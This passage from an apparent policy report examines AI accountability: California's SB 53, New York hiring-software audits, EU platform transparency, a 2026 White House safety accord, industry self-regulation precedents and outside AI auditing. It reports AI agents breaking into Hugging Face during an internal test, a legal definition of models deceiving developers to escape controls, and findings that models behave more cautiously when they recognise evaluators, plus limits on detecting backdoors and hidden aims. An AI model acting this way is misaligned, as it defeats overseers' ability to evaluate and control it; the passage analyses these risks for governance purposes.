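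| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation against certain safety staff; an anonymous internal channel | None of its own; general state labour law applies | A promise not to retaliate; EU whistleblower law also applies |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

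SB 53 requires the framework to describe how the company tests for catastrophic risk, what it does about the risks it finds, how it protects its model weights and how it responds to incidents. A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The report on each new model summarises the company's assessments and states how far outsiders took part. It is due by the time the company deploys the model, which would have answered the lawmakers' complaint about Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company may black out trade secrets and security details, but must explain why and keep the full version for five years.

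SB 53 defines a reportable incident narrowly. It covers a theft of model weights or a loss of control that kills or injures someone, and actual harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Nobody was hurt in the break-in at Hugging Face, so OpenAI would have had to report it only if it met the deception criterion, and lawyers could dispute whether it did. The report would have gone confidentially to the state's emergency office. The office publishes only an anonymised annual summary, starting in 2027, so SB 53 doesn't guarantee the public an account of each incident. The EU code sets a five-day deadline for reporting a serious cybersecurity breach, but that report also goes to a regulator.

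SB 53 also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and about whether a large developer is following its framework. Statements made in good faith are exempt if they were reasonable at the time. The maximum fine is $1 million, which is less than 18 hours' revenue for a developer that only just meets the revenue threshold. The EU's maximum fine rises with turnover, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined €600 million for giving regulators misleading information.

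### Enforcing rules that the companies wrote

Critics object that these laws hold companies to rules the companies wrote themselves. SB 53 lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no level of danger at which a company must stop. In 2025 xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a certain test. Under SB 53, a company that ignored such a limit in its framework could be fined, while one that promised only to "take honesty seriously" would have little to fear. The law may therefore encourage vague promises. Less than two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic removed its commitment to pause, although its staff gave reasons other than the law.

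Supporters reply that nobody yet knows how to write good thresholds into a statute, and that holding companies to their own commitments is better than waiting. An expert group convened by California's governor recommended this kind of transparency in June 2025, on the principle of "trust but verify". A large developer in California must now publish any material change to its framework, with its reasons, within 30 days, so it can no longer drop a safeguard quietly. The state's attorney general can also take a company to court for breaking its own rules. When OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026 and called its own framework ambiguous, the Midas Project argued that the release had broken SB 53, whereas a year earlier the dispute would have been only about reputation.

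The reply is convincing about promises companies have already made, but weaker about future ones, because a careful lawyer will now read every draft. The AI Act partly remedies this in Europe by requiring developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, so the Commission can find a framework inadequate even if the company followed it fully. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* describes the codes of practice as having "limited legal effect", and signing one doesn't create a legal presumption that a company complies. California can punish a company for breaking its framework, but it has much less power over one whose framework was weak from the start.

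### Hiring software in New York City

Since July 2023, New York City has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent audit for bias every year. They must also tell applicants about the tool and post a summary that compares how often it selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones.

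For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students act as job seekers and check the websites of 391 employers for audit results. The students found 18 audit summaries and 13 notices to applicants, so fewer than one employer in twenty had visibly posted an audit.

Wright and colleagues didn't conclude that the other 373 employers had broken the law. Some probably used no such tool. Others may have used one and decided that the law didn't cover it, because the city's rules apply only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human. Only the employer knows how much weight its recruiters give a score. Because New York's legislators let each employer decide privately whether the duty applies, an applicant who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer is breaking the law, has found a way around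 it or has nothing to disclose, which is the same problem that Dye's silent managers create.

The city department that enforces the law relied mainly on complaints, and it received two in the first two years. In December 2025 New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the department's work. The auditors called the city's helpline to report problems with hiring software, and operators sent 75% of the calls to the wrong place. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

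Those 17 cases are only possible violations, and the companies might have answers to some of them. Still, a gap that large suggests the department lacked the expertise or the will to look properly. Relying on complaints was also unlikely to work, because rejected applicants usually don't know that software scored them, let alone that an audit is missing.

### Hundreds of millions of reasons

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that removes a post or suspends an account must give the user a statement of reasons. The platform must name the rule the user broke and the facts it relied on, and disclose whether software detected the content or made the decision. Since September 2023, large platforms have also had to send a copy of each statement, without personal data, to a public database. Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci counted 353 million statements from the eight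 largest social media platforms in the first 100 days.

A platform can produce this many statements only by automating them. The form consists mostly of fixed categories, with some space for free text, so a statement may explain little. A user might read that her post broke the platform's rules on "scope of service" and still not know which sentence was the problem.

The same filings were more useful to researchers. Because every platform filled in the same fields, Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs could calculate that TikTok reported over 350 times as many decisions per user as X did. That might mean that TikTok removes far more, that X reports far less or that the two count differently, but a regulator can use the gap to decide where to ask questions. Trujillo and colleagues compared the database with the platforms' separate transparency reports. They found that a considerable share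 of the data was inconsistent, and that X's had the most inconsistencies. They partly blamed the database, which didn't suit everything the platforms had to report.

The Commission has fined at least one platform for breaching other transparency duties in the same act. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, partly because the platform's public archive of adverts left out details such as what an advert was about and who had paid for it.

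### When a duty produces a form letter

American lenders would find it hard to avoid the duty to explain, as New York's employers may have done. A customer knows when a bank has refused her a loan, and the refusal alone obliges the bank to give reasons. In New York the duty depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, and under California's new rules it will depend on how carefully an employee reviews one. New and Castro warned that companies would avoid explaining their software by handing decisions back to people. The New York and California rules leave companies an easier option: they can keep the software and have a person sign off on its decisions. The Consumer Credit Directive is better designed in this respect, because the borrower can ask for an explanation whenever automated processing was involved.

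New York could reduce the problem by requiring every large employer to file either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no tool the law covers. An employer that filed neither would then clearly be breaking the law, and one that signed a false statement would risk a penalty. Some employers would still sign carelessly, but an inspector could check a sample of the statements against the software the companies had bought, without waiting for a complaint.

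Companies also write vaguer explanations when the law lets them choose the level of detail. Explanations such as "equal weighting" and "scope of service" may be true, but nobody can use them to find a mistake. The American standard is stricter as written because it requires lenders to give the factors they actually scored, which an examiner with access to the model can check. No comparable count shows how often lenders meet this standard, so the fact that it has lasted a long time doesn't prove that their letters are good.

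A more detailed form wouldn't have helped CK much. Even after a specific order from a data protection authority and a final court judgment, the company sent her nothing new, because the city responsible for enforcing the judgment accepted the information she already had as sufficient. In Hamburg, where the same European regulation applied, applicants also received vague replies, but the authority investigated and imposed a fine.

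## Can an industry-run body hold companies to their word?

The phone customer in Vienna did not get her explanation even after a final judgment. Some companies and politicians would rather leave enforcement to the industry. In autumn 2026, six large AI developers promised President Donald Trump that they would check their own models and hire outside auditors. Three of the six were already planning a private body to set common standards. Stockbrokers, nuclear operators and chemical makers have regulated themselves before, with very different results.

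### One accord with two names

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of the six companies signed a short document at the White House: Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google and Elon Musk for xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) calls it the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after Trump's new name for AI. *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Both articles give the same date, signatories and four promises, so they describe the same document.

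Each company promised to do four things:

1. Monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release, and make sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. Give an internal team the power to check that this monitoring works and to get problems fixed.
3. Have an independent outside auditor or evaluator assess the same thing.
4. Have an independent committee of its board receive reports from all of these people and see that the company fixes what they find.

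The wording about break-ins follows the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed over the summer. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to work out standards. According to the text, some of this may eventually become law.

Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it. The agreement is therefore voluntary, like the commitments companies made to the Biden administration in 2023. It also deals mostly with safety and hardly at all with explanation. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four promises requires a company to tell the public what the auditor found.

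The September text had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to form its safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

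If a company names its auditor, anyone will be able to check whether it hired one by New Year. But the auditor may be hired a month before there are any standards to audit against, and each company will write its own standards. Six companies could therefore all pass their audits while doing quite different things, just as two developers can publish system cards that nobody can compare.

### A standards body without the government

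A common standard would help with that, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had begun planning one before the White House meeting. On 15 September OpenAI said the three were working on an idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. Digital Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reported that Hassabis had proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which regulates American stockbrokers.

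Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body, tentatively named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by early 2027. According to Li's (2026) summary of the report for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting safety incidents, and certify auditors. It would also set out how the companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made, which is the closest either plan comes to holding them to their word.

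The working group hasn't yet decided who may join, or whether the authority should test models itself. A centre in the US Commerce Department already does some testing, but some members of the group think it lacks the resources for the job. In *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, Stan (2026) adds that nobody has set out what the authority could do to a company that broke its rules.

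The companies had first wanted federal oversight. The White House drafted an executive order for a public-private regulator, but Li reports that the effort stalled after Zuckerberg and Huang opposed it publicly. The White House then told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government did anything more. Zuckerberg and Huang were happy to sign the September accord, which doesn't include a regulator.

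OpenAI itself wrote in June, in *A blueprint for a federal framework*, that the federal government has "unique capabilities that no private company can replicate", such as access to classified intelligence and expertise in biological and nuclear defence. Without the government's help, a private authority would have neither, and would struggle to judge whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

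### What FINRA can do to a stockbroker

The reference to FINRA is a little misleading, because most of FINRA's power comes from the state. Congress provided for associations of this kind in 1938, and a firm that sells securities to the American public must normally belong to one. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and hears appeals from members FINRA has punished. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel a firm. Expulsion is serious because the firm normally can't keep doing business with the public as a non-member. Anyone can also look up a broker's disciplinary record online for free.

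In June 2021 FINRA, a regulator that the brokerage industry pays for, fined the share-trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $12.6 million more. Robinhood had given customers false information, including about how much cash they had. It had also let software approve people for options trading, a risky kind of investment, with little human supervision. The software accepted answers that made no sense, such as those of customers under 21 who claimed to have traded options for more than three years. The case shows that an industry-funded body can punish a company for bad automated decisions and for misleading the people affected.

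FINRA also failed to catch Bernard Madoff, who ran the largest known investment fraud from a firm that belonged to FINRA and its predecessor for decades. He had held senior posts in the industry's organisations. The SEC missed the fraud too, despite repeated warnings, so having a government regulator behind an industry-run body doesn't guarantee that fraud will be caught.

The planned AI authority would be a private body like FINRA, but without its government backing. Developers could decline to join, and an expelled developer could keep selling its models. The authority could fine members only if they had agreed to fines by contract. Expelling a member might also be legally risky, since competitors who jointly shut out a rival can be sued under competition law. FINRA faces less of this risk because the SEC supervises it, but in 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably couldn't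 expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision.

### Nuclear operators and the next accident

The American nuclear industry is the usual example of self-regulation that worked. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979, the companies that ran reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They feared that if any one of them had another accident, the public might demand that all of them close. The political scientist Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

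INPO sends a team to grade each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff from other companies, who can recognize a badly run control room. The chief executives meet once a year and learn how their plants compare, so a bad grade can be embarrassing. It can also cost a company money, because INPO shares its ratings with the industry's mutual insurer.

Even peer pressure wasn't always enough. INPO warned the Philadelphia Electric Company for years about poor management at its Peach Bottom plant, but little changed. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then bluntly told the company's board that its executives were to blame, and the top two soon left. Peer pressure seems to have worked at Peach Bottom only after the government had closed the plant.

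Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer in the 1980s. INPO probably contributed, but the regulator also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

AI developers are also exposed, to some extent, to one another's failures. OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face led to political pressure on all its competitors. INPO has circulated lessons from one plant's mishaps to the others since its early years, and a standards authority that collected incident reports could do the same for AI. But most American utilities in 1979 had local monopolies and lost nothing by teaching a neighbour to run a reactor safely. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic compete for the same customers, and a detailed account of how a model escaped its test environment may also reveal how a company trains its models.

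INPO also keeps its plant evaluations confidential, partly so that operators will speak frankly to inspectors. The regulator can read them, and it publishes its own inspection findings. If the AI industry copied INPO's secrecy without a regulator that publishes its findings, AI models might well become safer, but the public would have to rely on the companies' assurances.

### The chemical industry's promise

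In December 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, owned by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide, killed thousands of people. The whole chemical industry's reputation suffered. Four years later the Chemical Manufacturers Association, the American trade body, adopted a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Companies promised to follow codes on matters such as preventing pollution, handling accidents and talking to their neighbours. They reported on their own progress, and nobody from outside checked the reports. The association didn't expel companies that fell short.

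In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested whether the programme worked. Shared codes and peer pressure might gradually change how members behaved, or some companies might join for the good name and do nothing. King and Lenox took the toxic emissions figures that American plants had to report to the government each year from 1987 to 1996, and weighted each chemical by its toxicity. They worked out how much a plant of a given size and industry would normally emit, and scored each company by how far it was above or below that. Then they compared how quickly members and non-members improved.

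Members improved no faster. If anything, they improved more slowly than chemical companies that had promised nothing.

Because companies chose whether to belong, this comparison can't fully rule out other explanations. For example, members may have already made the easy cuts. A 2013 study by Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger, covering 1988 to 2001, tried to account for the choice to join, and its result was worse for the programme. Members' plants released about 16% more toxicity-weighted pollution than comparable plants of non-members. In a companion study, however, they found that membership reduced accidents by roughly two-thirds.

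Both results could be true. An explosion injures a company's own workers, wrecks its equipment and attracts news coverage, whereas extra emissions drift over people who may never learn where they came from. A programme without penalties may help companies do what is already in their interest. If so, an AI standards body might do fairly well at preventing break-ins, which embarrass the developer, but badly at getting anyone to explain a refused loan, since the person harmed usually can't tell that the refusal was a mistake.

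Lenox and Jennifer Nash also compared four trade associations' programmes in 2003 and found that Responsible Care tended to attract the heavier polluters, which had the most to gain from looking clean. The forest and paper industry's programme, which did expel members, avoided this. The chemical association began to require outside certification only in the 2000s, more than a decade after Responsible Care started.

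King and Lenox could do their study only because the law made every large plant report its emissions, whether or not it belonged to the association. Researchers who want to test the AI accord in 2030 will have no such figures to compare unless governments require them.

### Why fear of a common disaster isn't enough

Simple arithmetic shows why INPO and Responsible Care turned out so differently. Suppose that six companies each have to decide whether to buy a safeguard that costs $10 million and spares the industry $30 million in expected losses from lawsuits and lost trust. Those losses fall equally on all six, so a company that buys the safeguard saves itself only $5 million.

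If all six companies buy the safeguard, each pays $10 million and avoids $30 million, so it is $20 million better off. But each would do even better by not buying it while the others did, because it would save $10 million and lose only $5 million. All six can therefore sincerely want the rule and still be tempted to break it. A fine of more than $5 million would remove the temptation if the industry body caught every breach. If it caught half of them, the fine would have to be more than $10 million.

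The calculation changes if one accident would hurt every company badly. Suppose going without the safeguard costs each of the six companies $15 million instead of $5 million. A company will then pay $10 million for it without the threat of a fine. Reactor owners were probably close to this position after 1979, but chemical companies were not, since a little extra pollution from one plant barely affected the others.

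This calculation ignores harm to outsiders. If leaving out the safeguard also cost the public $100 million, the companies would make the same choices unless courts or customers made them pay for some of it.

### What the AI plans have and lack

The three older bodies suggest six things to look for in an industry-run scheme.

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care at first | White House accord | Planned Standards Authority |
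|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Members suffer for each other's failures | Somewhat | Severely | Somewhat | Somewhat | Somewhat |
| Someone outside the company inspects | Yes | Yes, with staff from other plants | No | Promised | Planned, but who would test is undecided |
| Breaking the rules costs something | Fines, suspension, expulsion | Dearer insurance, pressure from peers | No | No | Undecided |
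| Companies can't easily stay out | Legal duty to join | All operators belong | Companies could leave the association | Voluntary | Undecided |
| A regulator stands behind it | Yes | Yes | For pollution law, but not for the codes | No | No longer in the plan |
| The public can see the results | Disciplinary records | No, though the regulator publishes its own findings | Emissions only, because of a separate law | No duty to publish | Undecided |

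Three industries are too few to show which of these conditions matters most. INPO succeeded without publishing its grades, and FINRA succeeded without much fear of a common disaster. But both had inspections, penalties and a regulator, while Responsible Care had none of these for its codes. Of these three, the White House accord has only inspections, which the companies have yet to carry out. The Standards Authority's founders could still add penalties by writing them into the membership contract.

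The law could help hold companies to their promises. California already lets its attorney general act when a large developer breaks its own published safety framework. If OpenAI copied the four promises into its framework, a "morally binding" pledge would become partly enforceable in California. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can also pursue companies that deceive consumers about what they do. But when Trump listed the agencies that would deal with misuse of AI, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA. Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

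A federal regulator would itself need some independence. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials at the Commerce Department's centre for testing advanced AI had been asked to report informally to a White House office. If this centre backed the Standards Authority, the authority's findings could depend partly on whether the sitting president was friendly with the company concerned.

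### Is it a start?

Trump gave the complexity of AI models as a reason for leaving the checking to the companies. "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models", he told reporters. Outsiders do start at a disadvantage, but nuclear reactors are complex too, and the government hired engineers and gave them the right to enter and inspect the plants. The UK's AI Security Institute and METR have both learned important things about models they didn't build, once they had access.

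The signatories mostly defended the accord as a first step. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg said it "isn't the only thing we will ever do" and that Amodei also called it a start. Trump's adviser David Sacks went further and announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for AI safety. A first step is useful, since an auditor who begins in January may find something in March. But the companies also took a first step in 2023, and the chemical industry took more than ten years to get from its first step to outside checks. A promise to do more would be easier to believe if it came with a date, as the December timetable shows on a small scale.

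Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, mostly likes the accord, as one would expect. Londoño (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" but warns that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. In August he had been harsher about an earlier voluntary framework for government testing, which the White House did not publish. According to the headline of the Cato Institute's *Cato's Londoño*, that framework wouldn't "reassure anyone". The accord improves on it in one respect, since everyone can read what the companies promised. But nobody outside will be able to read the audits, and that seems to deserve the same criticism.

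A better defence comes from BBB National Programs, a non-profit that runs self-regulation schemes for American advertisers and so has an interest in the answer. Its *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* (2026), which appeared before either plan, points out that regulators and courts often use voluntary standards to decide what counts as reasonable conduct. A developer that ignored the Standards Authority's testing rules might escape any penalty from the authority but later lose a negligence case for ignoring them. This works only if the standards are public and specific. BBB National Programs also insists that accountability requires standards, transparency, independent evaluation and a way to compare conduct with promises. The White House accord offers at most two of these four.

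The critics doubt that companies can judge their own case. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation* (2026) that someone has to ensure that AI companies decide in the public interest. Bill Gates has said that self-regulation isn't enough for AI, and Nick Clegg, who used to run Meta's global affairs, criticised it at a conference in Amsterdam. The accord's supporters can point to the outside auditor and the independent directors, which are real safeguards against an executive who ignores bad news. But a director's main duty is normally to the company, so a safeguard that costs the company $10 million, saves it $5 million and saves the public $100 million will look like a poor investment to a conscientious director.

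Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, concludes that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks, because the American people bear the consequences of unsafe decisions. Liability would make the company include the missing $100 million in its calculation. But it is slow and covers only harms that someone can trace, such as the Hugging Face break-in, which has already led to a class action. Defenders of the accord reply that Congress is deadlocked and the president opposes new rules, so the realistic alternative in 2026 was nothing. That is a fair reason to welcome the accord, though the companies' own opposition helped remove the stronger option.

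### Rules that suit the companies writing them

An industry body can also set rules that are too strict, if the burden falls mainly on smaller companies. Suppose the Standards Authority requires an audit costing $5 million a year. This would take half the revenue of a start-up that brings in $10 million, while a company with $10 billion in revenue would hardly notice it. Large developers could support such a rule in good faith because it would make their own models safer, and still welcome its effect on smaller rivals.

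Li reports that people in the industry already worry about this, especially for open-source developers, who may find it hard to take part in writing the standards. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that smaller companies made a similar complaint in August about the unpublished testing framework. They can't prepare for rules they can't read, while their larger competitors were present at the discussions.

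In the 1970s, a company used a boiler safety code against a smaller competitor. In 1971 the small company Hydrolevel was selling a new device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. A vice-president of its main competitor sat on the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' safety code. He helped draft a question to the committee about devices like Hydrolevel's, and the committee's chairman answered in a letter that made the new device sound unsafe. The competitor's salesmen then showed the letter to customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under competition law, even though it had not known what its volunteers were doing.

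The Standards Authority's founders can reply that they intend to cover only the most capable models. Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to face evaluation in the first round, though they could later if their models crossed the capability threshold. The limit would spare small companies the cost of evaluation, but the authority would set the threshold. Its founders could set it high enough to leave out a dangerous model from a company that didn't want to join, or low enough to catch a promising rival. Outsiders would find either hard to detect, because there is a respectable technical argument for almost any threshold.

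The choice of leaders might help. The working group has discussed Condoleezza Rice, a former secretary of state, and Arati Prabhakar, who was President Biden's science adviser, for the top posts, and METR's founder Beth Barnes as a possible scientific adviser. Some of the candidates had not yet been approached. Well-known outsiders would find it easier than an industry employee to refuse a request from one of the body's founders, provided the founders couldn't dismiss them or cut the budget in response.

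When FINRA wants to change a rule, the SEC normally publishes the proposal and invites comments before deciding whether to approve it. A small firm can object in public, and FINRA has to answer. Even without a regulator, the Standards Authority could publish its draft thresholds for comment, with the evidence for them and the names of the people who wrote them, though it could not copy the SEC's power to reject a proposal.

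## What can outside auditors and employees check?

Six AI companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, as Stan reported. What the auditors can confirm will depend on what the companies let them see. Their credibility will depend partly on who chose and paid them. Some facts may not be recorded in any file, in which case only employees can supply them.

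### Five kinds of access

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) found that at the end of 2025 most outside evaluators could only send a model questions and read its answers, as any customer can. An auditor can learn more from a version of the model without filters, the company's records, the model's inner workings and the company's staff. The table gives invented examples of what an auditor could check with each kind of access.

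| What the auditor can use | A claim she can check | A claim she can't check |
|---|---|---|
| The public product | "Our chatbot refuses these 500 questions about poisons." | "The model doesn't know how to make the poisons." |
| A version without filters | "Even without safeguards, the model fails this test of laboratory skills." | "We ran this test before we released the model." |
| Training and test records | "We ran the test before release and published every result." | "We have no models that we kept out of the records." |
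| The model's inner workings | "We removed this knowledge instead of teaching the model to refuse." | "The model has no hidden aims." |
| Interviews with staff | "Our safety team can delay a release, and has done so." | "Nobody here knew about the fault." |

An auditor who questions the public product sees how it really behaves, so *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) recommends such access as the minimum for any audit. It is enough for a matched-pair test of a lender. But when a chatbot refuses a question about poisons, a separate filter may have blocked the question, and the model itself may be able to answer it. Someone who stole the model could run it without the filter. Questioning is also an unreliable way to find a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*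 (2026).

A model may also treat an auditor differently from a customer. Researchers at Transluce, a non-profit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but changed who seemed to be asking. The models tended to answer people from AI labs a little more cautiously, as Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had recognised the person, but newer ones don't, which makes the effect harder to spot.

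An auditor can estimate the worst that could happen if a model's safeguards failed by testing it with the filters off, ideally using a version that was never trained to refuse. Her estimate depends on how thoroughly she tests, since a model that fails her test might pass with better instructions or a search tool.

An auditor needs the company's records to find out what it did before release. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) classes this as a form of "outside-the-box" access. If a company ran a safety test 20 times and published the best result, the log should include the other 19 runs, but it won't include any that nobody recorded. The auditor can partly check for unrecorded runs by adding up the computing power used for the recorded work and comparing it with what the company's machines could supply. If the records account for only 70% of it, she can ask about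 the other 30%.

An auditor with access to the model's weights can alter the model. To test whether the company removed dangerous knowledge, she can briefly retrain the model on related material. If it learns the subject much faster than a model that never knew it, the knowledge was probably still there. She can't rule out that the model has hidden aims, because the tools for interpreting its internal numbers are still too weak.

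Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who told Krywko he had audited around 30 AI companies, thinks interviews matter most. In his view, an auditor with a million documents gets no more done than one with none. Staff can explain which documents matter and whether anyone followed the written procedure. But an auditor can't prove from interviews that nobody knew about a fault, because people can keep quiet and some will have left the company.

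People with strong reason to investigate an incident may have less access to the AI system than the companies involved. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) distinguishes the developer, which can examine everything, from a company that uses the developer's model and has only its own logs and instructions to the model. An outside regulator typically starts with inputs and outputs and needs cooperation from the other two to see anything more. If a bank used another company's language model to assess loans, its regulator might need help from both the bank and the developer to explain a wrongful refusal.

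### How much an audit can rule out

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an auditor took on trust. They estimated the costs themselves, and the estimates are very uncertain.

| Level | Length | What auditors can find | What they can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Any gap between documents and practice; concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
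| Moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked test results | Problems outside the sample; undisclosed training runs | $1 million or more |
| High | Several years | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, even about small training runs | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

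After a limited audit, an auditor might report that she found no evidence in three weeks of testing that the model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. After a moderate audit, she might report that she had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure, but she would still be assuming that the company wasn't actively deceiving her.

Brundage and colleagues recommend limited assurance for every frontier developer and moderate assurance soon for the most advanced ones. In January 2026 they considered the two higher levels infeasible, but thought high assurance might be possible by early 2027 if companies and funders invested quickly.

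They also want auditors to examine the whole company. An auditor could correctly find a company's main chatbot well controlled but miss a less restricted model that only staff use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were running in an internal test, so an audit of ChatGPT alone would probably not have covered them. Findings can also go out of date quickly. If an auditor approves a bank's lending software in March and the bank changes its cut-off score in April, her report no longer describes the system in use.

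### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The Indian state of Gujarat has required its more polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit since 1996. The factory chooses and pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested whether hiring and paying auditors on other terms would make audits more honest. The study ran for two years from 2009 with the state's pollution regulator and covered 473 factories, most of them in textiles.

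Factories were paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant would have cost around 40,000, so some auditors were probably making up their readings. The researchers picked about half the factories at random and changed four things:

1. They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
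3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Under the old terms, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the limit for dust and soot from their boilers. When the engineers measured again, they found that 59% exceeded it. Across all pollutants, auditors had falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut such false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of terms at the same time and reported more pollution under the new ones, so the researchers hadn't simply hired more honest firms.

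About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the factories audited under the new terms than at those under the old terms. (A standard deviation measures how widely the readings are spread.) Most of the drop came from cleaner waste water at the dirtiest factories. Air pollution showed no clear change, and the share of readings within the limits hardly rose. The result is also affected by a few extremely dirty factories under the old terms. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks the difference to about 0.11, although Duflo and colleagues had reasons to think those readings were genuine.

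The experiment can't show which of the four changes mattered most, because every factory in the new scheme got all of them. Duflo and colleagues argue that each change depends on the others. If factories could still choose their auditors, an auditor would profit from a reputation for leniency. Without repeat readings, a factory could bribe its assigned auditor. When engineers repeat some of the readings, an auditor who invents ten has an 89% chance of having at least one of them repeated (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

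### Could AI audits work the same way?

AI auditors have a similar conflict of interest. Under the White House accord, each company hires its own auditor, and an auditor that wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Accounting firms have the same problem, so the Transparency Coalition's comparison of AI auditors to them in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* is only partly reassuring. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001, as a warning about auditors who get most of their income from a few large clients.

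Central payment of auditors would be fairly easy to copy by charging developers a levy. A second auditor could also repeat a random sample of the first one's tests, if the company kept the same version of the model available. Nobody can repeat an employee interview in the same way, because the employee has already heard the questions.

Assigning auditors at random would be harder. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the experiment's first year, all trained to measure the same pollutants. Few organisations can audit a frontier model, and a lottery might pick one without a biologist to judge a biological risk. Chiodo thinks an audit team needs an expert for every role on the development team. Developers could reduce the problem by letting a public body choose at random from teams it had already approved for each subject.

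Gujarat also had numerical limits and a regulator that enforced them. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off water or electricity to about a tenth of the factories, so their owners had good reason to fear an honest reading. There is no comparable limit on how deceptive a model may be, and a developer may be able to ignore an auditor's bad report. The experiment is therefore better evidence that new terms would make AI auditors more honest than that they would make AI companies safer.

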